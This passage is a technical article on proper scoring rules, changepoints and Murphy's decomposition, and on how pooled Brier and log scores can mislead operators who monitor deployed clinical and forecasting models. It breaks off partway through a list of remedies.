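# Scoring probability forecasts when the data change: proper scoring rules, changepoints and the monitoring of deployed AI models

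## Forecasts, scores and changes in the data

A scoring rule is a function that grades a probability forecast against what happened. Meteorologists devised early ones to check rain forecasts, and operators of machine-learning models now use the same functions to check deployed models. They usually average the score over many forecasts, which is easy to interpret while conditions stay the same. If a hospital begins to treat different patients, or an epidemic arrives, the average mixes performance under the old and new conditions. Statisticians use changepoint methods to estimate when a process changed. Operators can combine these methods with scoring rules to compute scores over periods when conditions were roughly stable.

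### The monitoring record

A monitoring record is a sequence with one entry per forecast. Each entry holds the model's inputs x, the probability p that the model gave to some event, and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not.

Clinical risk models produce records of this kind. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) proposed MedLog, a common format for these records, and tried it on four models in clinical use. One of these, BEACON, gives early warning of circulatory and respiratory failure in the intensive care unit of the University Hospital of Bern. It generated 223,840 MedLog records over 114 days and 212 admissions. A MedLog record includes the model's inputs and outputs, the patient's outcome, the time of the forecast and the version of the model. Without the time and version, it would be hard to tell a change in the patients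 from a change in the software. The format lets the hospital add the outcome later, once it is known.

A language model that answers forecasting questions produces the same kind of record. Its input is a question, which *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) defines as a yes-or-no statement plus a rule naming the source that determines the answer. The model returns a probability, and the outcome is known once that source has published. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, keeps such records for many systems. Its questions come from prediction markets and public databases, and according to the research group Epoch AI, a nightly run adds new questions and the answers to old ones. By July 2026, several systems built on language models were statistically indistinguishable on the benchmark from superforecasters, people with an outstanding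 record at this kind of prediction.

### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome y, (p − y)². The log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, so it is −ln p if the event occurred and −ln(1 − p) if it did not. Lower is better for both. The first row below gives the scores for a forecast of 10%, and the second row gives those for a forecast of 30%.

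| Forecast | Brier, event occurs | Brier, no event | Log, event occurs | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.303 | 0.105 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.204 | 0.357 |

The Brier score never exceeds 1, but the log score has no upper limit. A forecast of 0% for an event that then occurs gets an infinite log score, which makes any average that includes it infinite too.

Both rules extend to several classes. The Brier score becomes the sum, over all classes, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others. (With two classes this is twice the two-class score above, but the difference is only one of convention.) The log score is still minus the logarithm of the probability given to the class that occurred. Suppose a model gives a patient a 70% chance of going home, a 20% chance of going to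 a ward and a 10% chance of going to intensive care, and the patient goes to a ward. The Brier score is 0.49 + 0.64 + 0.01 = 1.14 and the log score is 1.609. If the model had split the other 80% evenly between home and intensive care, the Brier score would have fallen to 0.96, but the log score would have stayed the same because it depends only on the 20% given to the ward.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who wants the lowest expected score can do no better than to report the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. For the Brier score the proof takes three lines. Let q be the true probability and p the forecast. The expected score is

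q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the squared term, which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. The remainder depends only on the event, as *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) also sets out. For the log score, the expected value is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope in p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is negative below q and positive above it, so the only minimum is again at p = q.

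Plausible rules can fail this test, such as one that scores the absolute difference between forecast and outcome rather than the squared difference. If the true probability is 10%, a forecast of p has an expected score of 0.1 + 0.8p, so the forecaster does best by reporting zero. Counting wrong classifications is proper but not strictly proper. With a cut-off at 50%, forecasts of 10% and 30% both count as "no" and score the same, so counting errors cannot reveal that a model forecasts 10% for events that happen 30% of the time.

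The subject began with the worry about misreporting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote for the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters could raise their scores by "hedging", or forecasting something other than what they expected. Brier wanted a scheme that "cannot influence the forecaster in any undesirable way". In the paper's example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the forecasts scored 0.19 on Brier's doubled scale. Someone who could not tell one occasion from another would have done best to forecast 30% every time, scoring 0.42. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the log score two years later, in what *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables* (2013) describes as a discussion of fees and rational decisions. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the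 first clear statement of propriety to a 1956 paper by McCarthy.

The standard general account of proper scoring rules is Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a 2005 technical report that became a journal article in 2007. They count higher scores as better, but the signs are reversed here so that lower is better. For two classes, their main theorem can then be pictured using any curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 that bends downwards throughout. The score for a forecast p is the height of the tangent to the curve at p, measured at 1 if the event occurs and at 0 if it does not. If the true probability is q, the expected score is the tangent's height at q. The tangent lies above the curve except where it touches it, at p, so the expected score is lowest when p = q. The curve p(1 − p) gives the Brier score, and every other strictly proper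 rule, apart from some technical exceptions, has its own curve.

There are therefore infinitely many strictly proper rules. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two of them may rank a pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with unlimited data. The Brier score and the log score, for example, differ in how they weight the thresholds at which users act on a forecast. One doctor might treat a patient when the forecast is above 5%, while another waits for 40%. Each threshold reflects how that user weighs a needless treatment against a missed case. Up to a constant, the Brier score is the loss from these decisions averaged evenly over all thresholds. The log score gives extra weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, so it suits a monitor who cares about rare events, but a few forecasts can dominate the average.

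### Regimes and kinds of change

A regime is a period in which the process that produces inputs and outcomes is stable or nearly stable. A changepoint is a time when one regime ends and another begins. Records from Perth Children's Hospital provide a fairly clear example. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) simulated five years of service for a model that uses information available at triage to estimate the chance that the hospital will admit a child. Until 2021 the patients resembled those of the first year. From January 2022, around the time of Western Australia's largest Covid wave, a classifier could distinguish new patients from the first year's almost without error. As a first approximation, the years before January 2022 form one regime and that month is a changepoint.

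At a changepoint, the inputs, the frequency of the event, or the relation between the inputs and the event may change. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) lists shifts in patient populations, disease prevalence, measurement practices and workflows as the usual clinical causes. These correspond loosely to three technical terms.

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs a model receives, while the risk for any given input stays the same. The Perth hospital admitted 47.6% of children from regional or remote postcodes and 18.8% of those from the city. If the regional or remote share rose from 5% to 10% and nothing else changed, the overall admission rate would rise from about 20% to about 22%. A model that had learned the correct risk for each postcode would still give correct risks.

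Label shift occurs when an event becomes more or less common but the cases with the event look the same as before, and so do the cases without it. A study of Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels, gives an example that compares places rather than times. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* reports serious coronary aneurysms in 2.4% of a cohort in Suzhou and 9.7% of a cohort in Fuzhou. If this were pure label shift, Bayes' rule would multiply every patient's odds by the same factor, about 4.4, and adding a single constant to the model's log-odds would correct its forecasts. The researchers corrected only the intercept, which is consistent with label shift but doesn't prove it.

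Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes that no such uniform correction accounts for. In Perth, the way triage priority, presenting complaint and some other features related to admission changed after 2021, and an unretrained model began to underestimate admissions among the children it rated at higher risk. Williams and colleagues themselves use "concept drift" more broadly, for any decline in performance as populations and workflows change.

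Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept drift can depend on which variables are recorded. The Perth hospital does not routinely take vital signs at triage, so they were not among the model's inputs. Suppose sicker children began to arrive, with worse vital signs but the same triage details. If vital signs were recorded, this would be covariate shift. Given only the model's inputs, it would be concept drift, because children with the same inputs would now need admission more often. The same ambiguity arises when a model forecasts 10% for every case while the true rate of the event moves from 10% to 30%. The forecasts and outcomes can show that something changed, but the inputs are needed to identify what changed.

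Changes also differ in how they develop over time. The Perth change was abrupt enough to date, but a gradual change has no single date. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* follows a model of severe tooth loss, built on 2016 survey data and never updated, through later rounds of the same survey. The ratio of observed to expected cases fell from 1.01 in 2016 to 0.79 in 2024, when the model predicted about 27% more cases than the survey found. Over the same years, the model's Brier score first improved, to 0.0852 in 2020, and then worsened to 0.0896. The paper suggests that the pandemic's effect on dental care may explain the dip, so the data may have undergone both a temporary disturbance and a slower trend.

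Recurring change brings back an earlier regime. The emergency department in Perth saw 214 children a day in an average August and 161 in January. In the MedLog trials, Noori and colleagues found that a model predicting whether patients would attend appointments did worse during severe weather. When change recurs, older data can be more relevant than newer data, so last August may be a better guide to this August than July is.

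### Past, present and future performance

People use an average score to judge how well the model did over some past period, how well it is doing now, or how well it will do next.

An assumption of stability is needed to draw conclusions about future scores, but not to describe past ones. The average score from January to June describes those months' forecasts, however often conditions changed in between. Proper scoring rules also remain proper when conditions change. *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment* (Lindgren, 2026) explains that if every case has its own true probability, the expected average score is the average of the expected scores, and each of those is lowest when the forecast for that case is the true probability. Contest results can also describe the past without assuming stability. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters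 beat a team of the ten best forecasting bots by 0.26 points per question that summer. The margin was far too small to show that the professionals were better forecasters (p = 0.935), but as a tally of that summer's questions it requires no assumption that one month resembled the next.

Reading an average as the model's present performance assumes that the conditions in the window still hold. Suppose the event rate is 10% for the first 800 cases of a record and 30% for the last 200. About 140 of the 1,000 cases will be events, a rate of 14%, which is correct for the whole record but wrong for either regime and less than half the current rate. All statistics that accumulate from the day of deployment have this property. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) describes a test of whether forecast probabilities match observed frequencies, which a hospital can update with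 each new patient from a few running sums. Because the sums go back to deployment, the test covers the whole period since then, and the paper proposes restarting them every month or quarter to deal with drift. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) allows the data distribution to change at every step, but the risk it tracks is also an average over all steps so far. A benchmark can also depend on an old measurement. ForecastBench has fresh questions every night, but it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the institute warns that the extrapolation behind its comparison grows less reliable with time.

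Claims about future performance also require that the present regime will last or that somebody can foresee the next one. In the Perth simulation, the researchers added up each day's forecast probabilities and compared the total with the number of children admitted. The model that was never retrained was off by an average of 2.7 beds a day in 2019 and 10.6 in 2024. A bed manager who had used the 2019 figure to plan for 2024 would have underestimated the average error by a factor of nearly four, although the figure was right for 2019. With weekly retraining, the average error fell from about 2.5 beds to 1.8 over the same years, so admissions had not become harder to predict.

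## What a change in the data does to the log and Brier scores

In the Perth simulation, both models were scored on the same patients and the retrained one did well, so the researchers could tell that the older model was at fault. Most operators have no such comparison and see only one average score. That score can get worse because the outcomes have become less predictable or because the forecasts are further from the true probabilities. It can also improve while the forecasts get worse.

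### The two parts of an expected score

For a true probability q and a forecast p, the derivation in the previous section ended with

expected Brier score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term is the outcome uncertainty, which no forecaster with the same information could remove. It peaks at 0.25 when q is 50% and is zero when the event is impossible or certain. The second term is the model error.

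The expected log score splits in the same way. Adding and subtracting the expected score of a correct forecast gives

expected log score = [−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)] + [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))].

The first bracket is the outcome uncertainty, which for this score is the entropy of q. Its maximum, again at 50%, is 0.693. The second bracket is the model error, here the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a forecast distribution lies from the true one. It is zero only when p = q. Lindgren derives similar splits for forecasts of continuous quantities, where the expected squared error is the variance of the outcome plus the squared gap between the forecast mean and the true mean.

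The table gives the expected scores of a model that forecasts 10% for every case, both when the true rate is 10% and after that rate rises to 30% or falls to 2%.

| True rate | Brier: outcome uncertainty | Brier: model error | Brier: total | Log: outcome uncertainty | Log: model error | Log: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 |
| 30% | 0.210 | 0.040 | 0.250 | 0.611 | 0.154 | 0.765 |
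| 2% | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.026 | 0.098 | 0.051 | 0.149 |

When the rate rises to 30%, the Brier score rises by 0.16. Outcome uncertainty accounts for 0.12 of this and model error for 0.04, so the score of a forecaster who switched to 30% on the day of the change would still have risen by three quarters as much. The log score rises by 0.44, of which 0.286 is outcome uncertainty and 0.154 is model error. An operator who attributed the whole rise to model error would overstate that error by a factor of four with the Brier score and nearly three with the log score.

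The division between the two parts depends on what the forecaster could have known. Suppose half the new cases have some recorded symptom, and the event rate is 50% with the symptom and 10% without it. The overall rate is still 30% and the model's expected Brier score is still 0.25. But for anyone who can see the symptom, only 0.17 of this score is outcome uncertainty and 0.08 is model error, because the model's 10% forecast is right for cases without the symptom and 40 points too low for cases with it. An operator never observes q directly and has to estimate the two parts from many cases, usually with Murphy's decomposition, which the next section explains.

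Both scores stay proper through any changepoint, as the previous section noted, even if the cases are not independent. Let q be the probability of the next event given everything known when the forecast is due, including all earlier outcomes. Given that information, the expected score is lowest when the forecast p equals q, provided that the forecast does not affect the outcome. The lowest attainable expected score does change at a changepoint. In the example, it rises from 0.09 to 0.21 for the Brier score.

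### How a raw score can mislead

The last row of the table shows the more dangerous change. If the rate falls to 2%, the Brier score improves from 0.09 to 0.026 and the log score from 0.325 to 0.149, although the forecast is now five times the true rate. A doctor who treats patients when the forecast is above 5% would still treat all of them, at a true risk of 2%, while the monitoring chart showed improved scores.

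The expected Brier score can be rearranged as p² + q(1 − 2p), so for a fixed forecast p it changes linearly with the event rate q. With a forecast of 10%, each percentage point increase in the event rate adds 0.008 to the score, whether the rate is moving towards the forecast or away from it. Any fixed forecast below 50% scores better as the event becomes rarer.

The line is flat for a forecast of exactly 50%, because a model that forecasts 50% for everything has a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.693 at any event rate. If the rate falls from 50% to 10%, the outcome uncertainty in the Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.09 and the model error rises from zero to 0.16. The score stays at 0.25, although the model was perfectly calibrated before the change and now overestimates the event rate by 40 percentage points.

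Comparing scores for different outcomes causes the same problem. *Predicting completion and early dropout in routine-care internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy* describes two models built on patients from 2013 to 2021 and tested on patients from 2022 to 2024. The model for early dropout had a Brier score of 0.064, and the model for completing treatment had one of 0.223. But only 6.9% of the later patients dropped out early, and a forecast of 6.9% for everybody would also have scored about 0.064. In the same group, 62.4% completed treatment, and a forecast of 62.4% for everybody would have scored 0.235. Only the completion model improved on the constant forecast, and only slightly, even though its Brier score was much worse.

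In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) put 3,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket to six language models, which had to answer without looking anything up. All six had better Brier scores on questions settled from 30 June 2025 onwards than on questions settled by the end of 2024. The score for Anthropic's Claude Opus improved from 0.207 to 0.193. However, the later outcomes were more lopsided, so a constant forecast at each period's overall rate would have improved by slightly more, from 0.233 to 0.215. Calibration improved and discrimination (the ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones) declined, but the 0.014 fall in the raw score does not show either change.

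### Rare events

The two rules also penalize errors differently. If the true rate is 30%, forecasts of 10% and 50% have the same model error under the Brier score, 0.04, because both miss by 20 percentage points. Under the log score, the error is 0.154 for 10% and 0.082 for 50%. The forecast of 10% has the larger error because the log score responds more to ratios, and 10% is only a third of the true rate.

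For rare events this difference is very large. Suppose a model gives a surgical complication a 0.1% chance when the true rate is 1%. The expected Brier score is 0.00998, of which 0.0099 is outcome uncertainty, so the model error from a tenfold underestimate is less than 1% of the score. The expected log score is 0.070, and model error is 0.014 of that, or 20%. If both the forecast and the true rate were ten times smaller, model error would be 0.08% of the Brier score but still 15% of the log score.

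These percentages somewhat exaggerate the log score's practical advantage. If an operator scores the model and a correct forecast of 1% on the same cases, much of the noise cancels. The log score then needs a little over half as many cases as the Brier score to show the difference equally clearly, which is a useful gain but far less than a twentyfold one.

A related problem arises when a benchmark mixes questions with different base rates. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) considers a benchmark with 50 questions whose answers are evenly balanced and 50 about events with a 5% rate. A forecaster who knew only these rates would have an average Brier score of about 0.149. One who predicted every rare event perfectly but knew only the base rate for the other questions would still average 0.125. The paper argues that no skill on very rare events can make up for failing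 to separate 40% chances from 60% ones. That is true only if "very rare" means below about 1%, because separating the 40% cases from the 60% cases saves 0.01 per question, while perfect foresight of events with a 5% rate saves 0.0475. The paper's advice to report the Brier score, the log score and calibration together does not depend on that argument.

The drawback of the log score's sensitivity is that the score has no upper limit. If an event happens after the model gave it one chance in a million, that forecast scores 13.8. In an average over 1,000 cases, it alone adds 0.014, as much as the persistent tenfold error in the example above. An operator who sees the average jump has to find out whether the model is wrong in general or was extremely overconfident once.

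Some of the live tests covered later need bounded scores, but capping the log score makes it improper. Suppose the operator counts every log score above 4.605, the score for an event forecast at 1%, as 4.605. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 1% chance now expects a score of 0.056 from reporting 1% and 0.046 from reporting zero. Because lower scores are better, the forecaster has an incentive to report zero. The same is true for any event with a probability below about 2.7%.

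Limiting the forecasts is safer. Before computing the score, the operator can raise every forecast below 1% to 1% and lower every forecast above 99% to 99%. The rule remains proper but is no longer strictly proper, because forecasts of 0.1% and 1% receive identical scores. The model that underestimated the probability of a complication tenfold would therefore score as well as a correct one.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

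Under covariate shift, outcome uncertainty rises if more cases have risks near 50% and falls if fewer do. In the earlier example from Perth, the share of children from regional or remote postcodes rose from 5% to 10%. The expected Brier score of a model with the correct risk for each group would rise from 0.157 to 0.162, entirely because outcome uncertainty would increase.

Model error can also grow under covariate shift if the model was already inaccurate for a group that becomes more common. If the Perth model had given every child the 18.8% risk of children from the city, its error on regional children would have been 28.8 percentage points both before and after the change. As their share doubled, the contribution of model error to the average score would have doubled too, from 0.004 to 0.008, although the model would have been no worse for any individual child.

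Label shift changes both outcome uncertainty and model error. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) gives the example of a model trained at a hospital where 10% of patients had sepsis and then used at one where 20% did. Suppose the model relies on a single test, which is positive for 80% of patients with sepsis and 20% of patients without it. At the first hospital, the correct risks are 31% after a positive test and 2.7% after a negative one. At the second, they are 50% and 5.9%. If the model keeps its old forecasts, its expected Brier score rises from 0.075 to 0.130. Of that increase, 0.043 comes from greater outcome uncertainty and 0.013 from model error. Multiplying the odds in each forecast by 2.25 would remove the model error but not the added outcome uncertainty.

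The model's ability to rank patients would not change. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen case with the event received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case without it (ties count as half). An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Pure label shift does not change the AUC because the cases within each of these two groups look the same as before, so a monitor that tracked only the AUC would miss the problem.

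Concept drift can change the two parts of the score, model error and outcome uncertainty, in any combination. A correct model becomes wrong at the inputs whose risk has changed, while a model that was already wrong may become more or less so. Outcome uncertainty rises where the risks move towards 50% and falls where they move away from it. Ranking can also get worse, since some cases may overtake others in risk. In Perth, the AUC of Williams and colleagues' model fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024 without retraining, and from 0.851 to 0.838 with weekly retraining. Retraining could therefore recover most of the lost discrimination, and the remaining fall of 0.013 roughly indicates how much harder the children had become to rank from the same information.

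### Changed relationships and unchanged scores

In *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (2021), the economist Barbara Rossi shows that breaks in a model's parameters, meaning changes in the relationships inside it, are neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in its forecasting performance. She argues against relying on tests for these breaks to detect forecasting problems.

In one of Rossi's examples, an outcome y depends on an earlier measurement x through y = βx + noise. The forecaster believes that y is unpredictable and always forecasts zero, so the expected squared error is the variance of the noise plus β² times the variance of x. Suppose x has variance 1 throughout, and that initially β = 0 and the noise variance is 1. The expected error is then 1. If β rises to 0.6 and the noise variance falls to 0.64, the expected error is 0.64 + 0.36, which is still 1 even though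 the relationship between x and y has changed. A forecaster who used x could now reduce the error to 0.64, but monitoring only the old model's score would not reveal this.

In another example, β stays fixed while the variance of x grows, so the error of the zero forecast grows even though no parameter of interest has changed. Covariate shift has the same effect on a yes-or-no forecast. The constant forecast of 50% is the yes-or-no version of the case where the relationship changes but the score does not. Rossi adds that similar examples exist for forecasts of whole distributions evaluated with the log score.

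Rossi concludes that people who care about forecasting performance should test the performance itself, with methods that allow it to vary over time. That seems right for an operator deciding whether a model is still good enough to use. But someone repairing the model also needs to know which relationship changed, and a score doesn't show that. Rossi acknowledges this in the survey by citing the economist Diebold, who argued that tests based on forecasts can have less power than direct tests of a specific feature of a model, such as the stability of its parameters.

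Intensive care records from southern Poland show that the relationships between patient characteristics and death can change considerably without much effect on the forecasts. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues, 2026) covers 25,344 admissions to 34 units between 2010 and early 2020, divided into five consecutive periods with equal numbers of admissions. Of the 37 patient characteristics used to model the risk of death, 15 had a relationship to death that differed between periods. Some of these differences may reflect which hospitals took part, since the number of contributing units fell from 29 in the first period to 15 in the last.

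The researchers then fitted the model to the earlier periods and tested it on the next one, four times in all. Its AUC on the unseen periods was 0.759, 0.752, 0.781 and 0.795, compared with 0.769 for a model fitted to all the data and tested on the same data. The relative weights of the characteristics also stayed reasonably stable, but the predictions of overall mortality became less accurate. In the last period the model predicted that 44.4% of patients would die, and 40.5% did. An overestimate of 3.9 points for every patient would add only 0.0015 to the Brier score, which few operators would notice. However, a unit that used the model to judge its own care could have mistaken the gap for success in saving lives.

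### Performance as models age

The tooth-loss model in *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* is a good test of these ideas because nobody updated it for eight years. The researchers trained it on 379,903 people from the 2016 round of a large US health survey, using 19 characteristics such as age, income and smoking. They then applied it to the 2018, 2020, 2022 and 2024 rounds. The five rounds together covered 2.18 million respondents. The third row below is calculated from the first, and the last row is the average gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies.

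| | 2016 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents with severe tooth loss | 20.2% | 16.3% |
| Model's Brier score | 0.0936 | 0.0896 |
| Brier score of a constant forecast at that year's rate | 0.161 | 0.136 |
| AUC | 0.864 | 0.850 |
| Calibration error | 0.7 points | 3.5 points |

The model's Brier score was better in 2024 than in 2016. But severe tooth loss had become less common, and a constant forecast that gave everyone the current year's rate would have improved about six times as much. The model's score was 42% below the constant forecast's in 2016 and 34% below it in 2024. The model's faults may not explain all of this narrowing, because people's true risks may have become more alike, which would leave any model less room to improve on the constant forecast.

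The calibration error is easier to interpret. It reflects the overprediction described earlier, as the average forecast in 2024 was about 20.7% and the actual rate was 16.3%. An error of this size, if it were the same across all forecasts, would add only about 0.002 to the Brier score, and the AUC barely changed. Some of the drift may also come from measurement, since respondents reported their own tooth loss and the way the survey was administered changed over the period.

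Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, followed three models for longer and at shorter intervals. They trained the models on 2013 data to predict death, pneumonia and unplanned readmission within 30 days of surgery at US veterans' hospitals, and evaluated them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The full data set covered 1.74 million operations. At the start, the Brier scores were 0.009 for death, 0.019 for pneumonia and 0.074 for readmission. The scores differ mostly because some outcomes were more common than others. Each model was only about 12% to 16% better than a constant forecast.

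Calibration worsened in all three models over the decade, and overall performance changed most in the readmission model. The readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%, which alone would lower the Brier score of a correct constant forecast from 0.084 to 0.068. Here too, anyone tracking the raw score could have missed a worsening model because the outcome had become easier to predict.

The models did not deteriorate at a steady rate. Davis and colleagues also ran a second version of each model, which they updated whenever an automatic detector found that calibration had worsened. They made twelve recalibrations across the three models, including four in 2014, the first year after training, and four in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted surgery. The updates steadied the calibration of the death and pneumonia models but did not restore their original accuracy, which is the share of patients the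 models put on the correct side of a fixed cut-off. For the readmission model, the updates restored both calibration and accuracy.

How fast a model loses accuracy also depends on its design. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained image classifiers to tell male from female pupils in American high-school portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. They trained each classifier on all portraits up to a certain date and tested it on later ones. The best convolutional networks, which pick out small local patterns, were 92.8% accurate on portraits from the period they had trained up to and about 79% accurate on later ones. A simple network with no built-in assumptions about spatial layout started at 69% and lost 7 percentage points. The researchers think the details that helped most within a period, such as those tied to hairstyle and clothing, were also the first to go out of date.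 The proportions of male and female portraits stayed roughly equal over time, so a change in class frequencies is unlikely to explain the losses.

The same experiment on scientific abstracts found much less ageing. The models had to assign each abstract to one or more of seven subject categories, and most lost only about three points of AUC on later years, whatever their design. They all started from the same pretrained representation of language, which already captured most of what the task required.

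## What goes wrong when scores from different regimes are averaged

Operators can estimate the parts of a score from the forecasts and outcomes in a monitoring record, using a method from the meteorologist Allan Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). But both this method and the skill scores that people use to put a Brier score in context can mislead when a record covers more than one regime.

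### Murphy's decomposition

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, derives the method by comparing three sets of forecasts for the same outcomes. The first set is the model's own. The second is a recalibrated version: the analyst groups the cases by forecast and replaces each forecast with the frequency of the event in its group. If the event occurred in 30% of the cases to which the model gave 10%, all those forecasts become 30%. The third is a constant forecast equal to the event rate in the whole record. Writing B for the average Brier score,

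outcome uncertainty = B(constant)

discrimination = B(constant) − B(recalibrated)

miscalibration = B(model) − B(recalibrated)

and therefore

B(model) = outcome uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration.

Outcome uncertainty is r(1 − r), where r is the overall event rate. It is the uncertainty facing someone who knows only that rate. Discrimination is the average squared distance between the group frequencies and r, and miscalibration is the average squared distance between the forecasts and their group frequencies. Subtracting discrimination from outcome uncertainty leaves the uncertainty facing someone who also sees the forecasts. Some of this remaining uncertainty may be removable, because the inputs can contain information that the model ignores.

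Siegert points out that the same subtractions work for any score, including the log score. If almost every forecast is different, the groups become too small to be useful, so analysts sort the forecasts into bins or fit a curve instead. (In short windows the estimates of discrimination and miscalibration are also biased, as a later section explains.)

The single-test sepsis model from the previous section shows how the parts change when it moves to a hospital with twice as much sepsis. The parts may not add up exactly because of rounding.

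| Sepsis rate | Outcome uncertainty | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.015 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.17 |
| 20% | 0.160 | 0.042 | 0.013 | 0.130 | 0.19 |

The last column is the Brier skill score, 1 − B(model)/B(reference), which is the model's proportional improvement over a reference forecast, here the constant forecast. It is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts as good as the reference and negative for worse ones. With this reference, the score equals (discrimination − miscalibration) / outcome uncertainty.

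Gneiting and Raftery explain that meteorologists adopted skill scores to adjust for differences in how predictable the weather is across places and seasons. The table shows that the adjustment is imperfect. Discrimination nearly tripled between the hospitals, although the test was no better at telling patients apart, and the skill score rose slightly even after the model had become miscalibrated.

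### Two forecasters and two regimes

Averaging scores across regimes causes larger problems. Suppose a record has two regimes with equal numbers of cases and event rates of 10% and 50%. One forecaster always gives the current regime's rate, and another always gives 30%.

| | First regime | Second regime | Whole record |
|---|---|---|---|
| States each regime's rate: Brier score | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
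| States each regime's rate: skill score | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Always says 30%: Brier score | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Always says 30%: miscalibration | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |

Within each regime, the first forecaster gives every case the same probability, scores the same as the constant reference and has an AUC of 0.5. Over the whole record, the event rate is 30%, so the constant reference scores 0.21. The forecaster scores 0.17, which gives it a skill score of 0.19, and its pooled AUC is 0.74.

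The second forecaster is wrong by 20 percentage points on every case, but the errors have opposite signs in the two regimes, and the event occurs in exactly 30% of all cases. Murphy's decomposition of the whole record therefore shows no miscalibration.

Both results come from the variance of the regimes' event rates, which is 0.2² = 0.04. Adding it to the average uncertainty within the regimes, 0.17, gives the pooled outcome uncertainty of 0.21. For the first forecaster, the pooled decomposition counts this variance as discrimination. For the second, it counts the 0.04 of miscalibration within each regime as outcome uncertainty, as if no forecaster could have avoided it.

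The model that keeps forecasting 10% while the event rate moves from 10% to 30% is an intermediate case. Its miscalibration is zero before the change and 0.04 afterwards, which averages 0.02 if the regimes are equally long. The event rate over the whole record is 20%, so miscalibration computed on the pooled data is only 0.01. Pooling can lower the measured miscalibration but never raise it, because the square of the average error is at most the average of the squared errors.

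### Skill from nothing

Hamill and Juras (2006) showed in *Measuring forecast skill* that several standard measures in meteorology have this flaw. Hamill had earlier published results in which forecasts of wind speed five days ahead looked much better than experience suggested they could be.

They simulated a planet with two small islands where weather forecasting is impossible. Each day's maximum temperature was drawn at random from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of α on the first island and −α on the second. Each day's forecast consisted of 100 more random draws from the same island's distribution, and the share of them above zero was the forecast probability of a temperature above zero. These draws were independent of the day's actual temperature, so the forecasts had zero skill on each island. They generated 40,000 days per island for each value of α.

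The pooled skill score rose as the two islands' climates moved apart. If α is 1, for example, the event has a probability of 84% on one island and 16% on the other, and the pooled Brier skill score is about 0.46. The reference forecast is 50% every day, which is wrong for both islands, so random draws from the correct climate easily beat it. Pooling also makes it harder to tell a good model from a mediocre one, since both get nearly perfect scores when α is large.

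In a second simulation, Hamill and Juras examined how pooling weights the cases. The event was now a temperature above 2. Forecasts on the first island were still useless, while those on the second had a correlation of 0.9 with the actual temperature. They then made temperatures on the second island more variable without changing that correlation. One of their measures was the equitable threat score, which is used for yes-or-no forecasts. It is the number of correct forecasts of the event divided by the number of days on which the event was forecast or occurred, after removing the successes expected by chance.

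At first the event occurred on 2% to 3% of days on both islands. The islands scored 0.00 and 0.42, and the pooled score was 0.19, close to the midpoint. After the change, the event occurred on 26% of days on the second island, which scored 0.53. The pooled score rose to 0.50, because more than 98% of the correct forecasts of the event now came from that island.

The effect is also large in real forecasts. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of forecasts of more than 5 mm of precipitation in a day across the contiguous United States. The pooled equitable threat score was about 0.415. When they divided the country into six categories by how often such precipitation fell and scored each separately, the average was about 0.28. They add that pooling different seasons or times of day should distort scores in the same way, so the problem also applies to regimes in time.

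They propose two main remedies for the Brier skill score:

- Score the reference separately in each regime, using that regime's event rate, and average these reference scores before computing a single skill score. In the earlier example the reference then scores 0.17. The forecaster who states each regime's rate has a skill of 0, and the one who always says 30% has a skill of −0.24.
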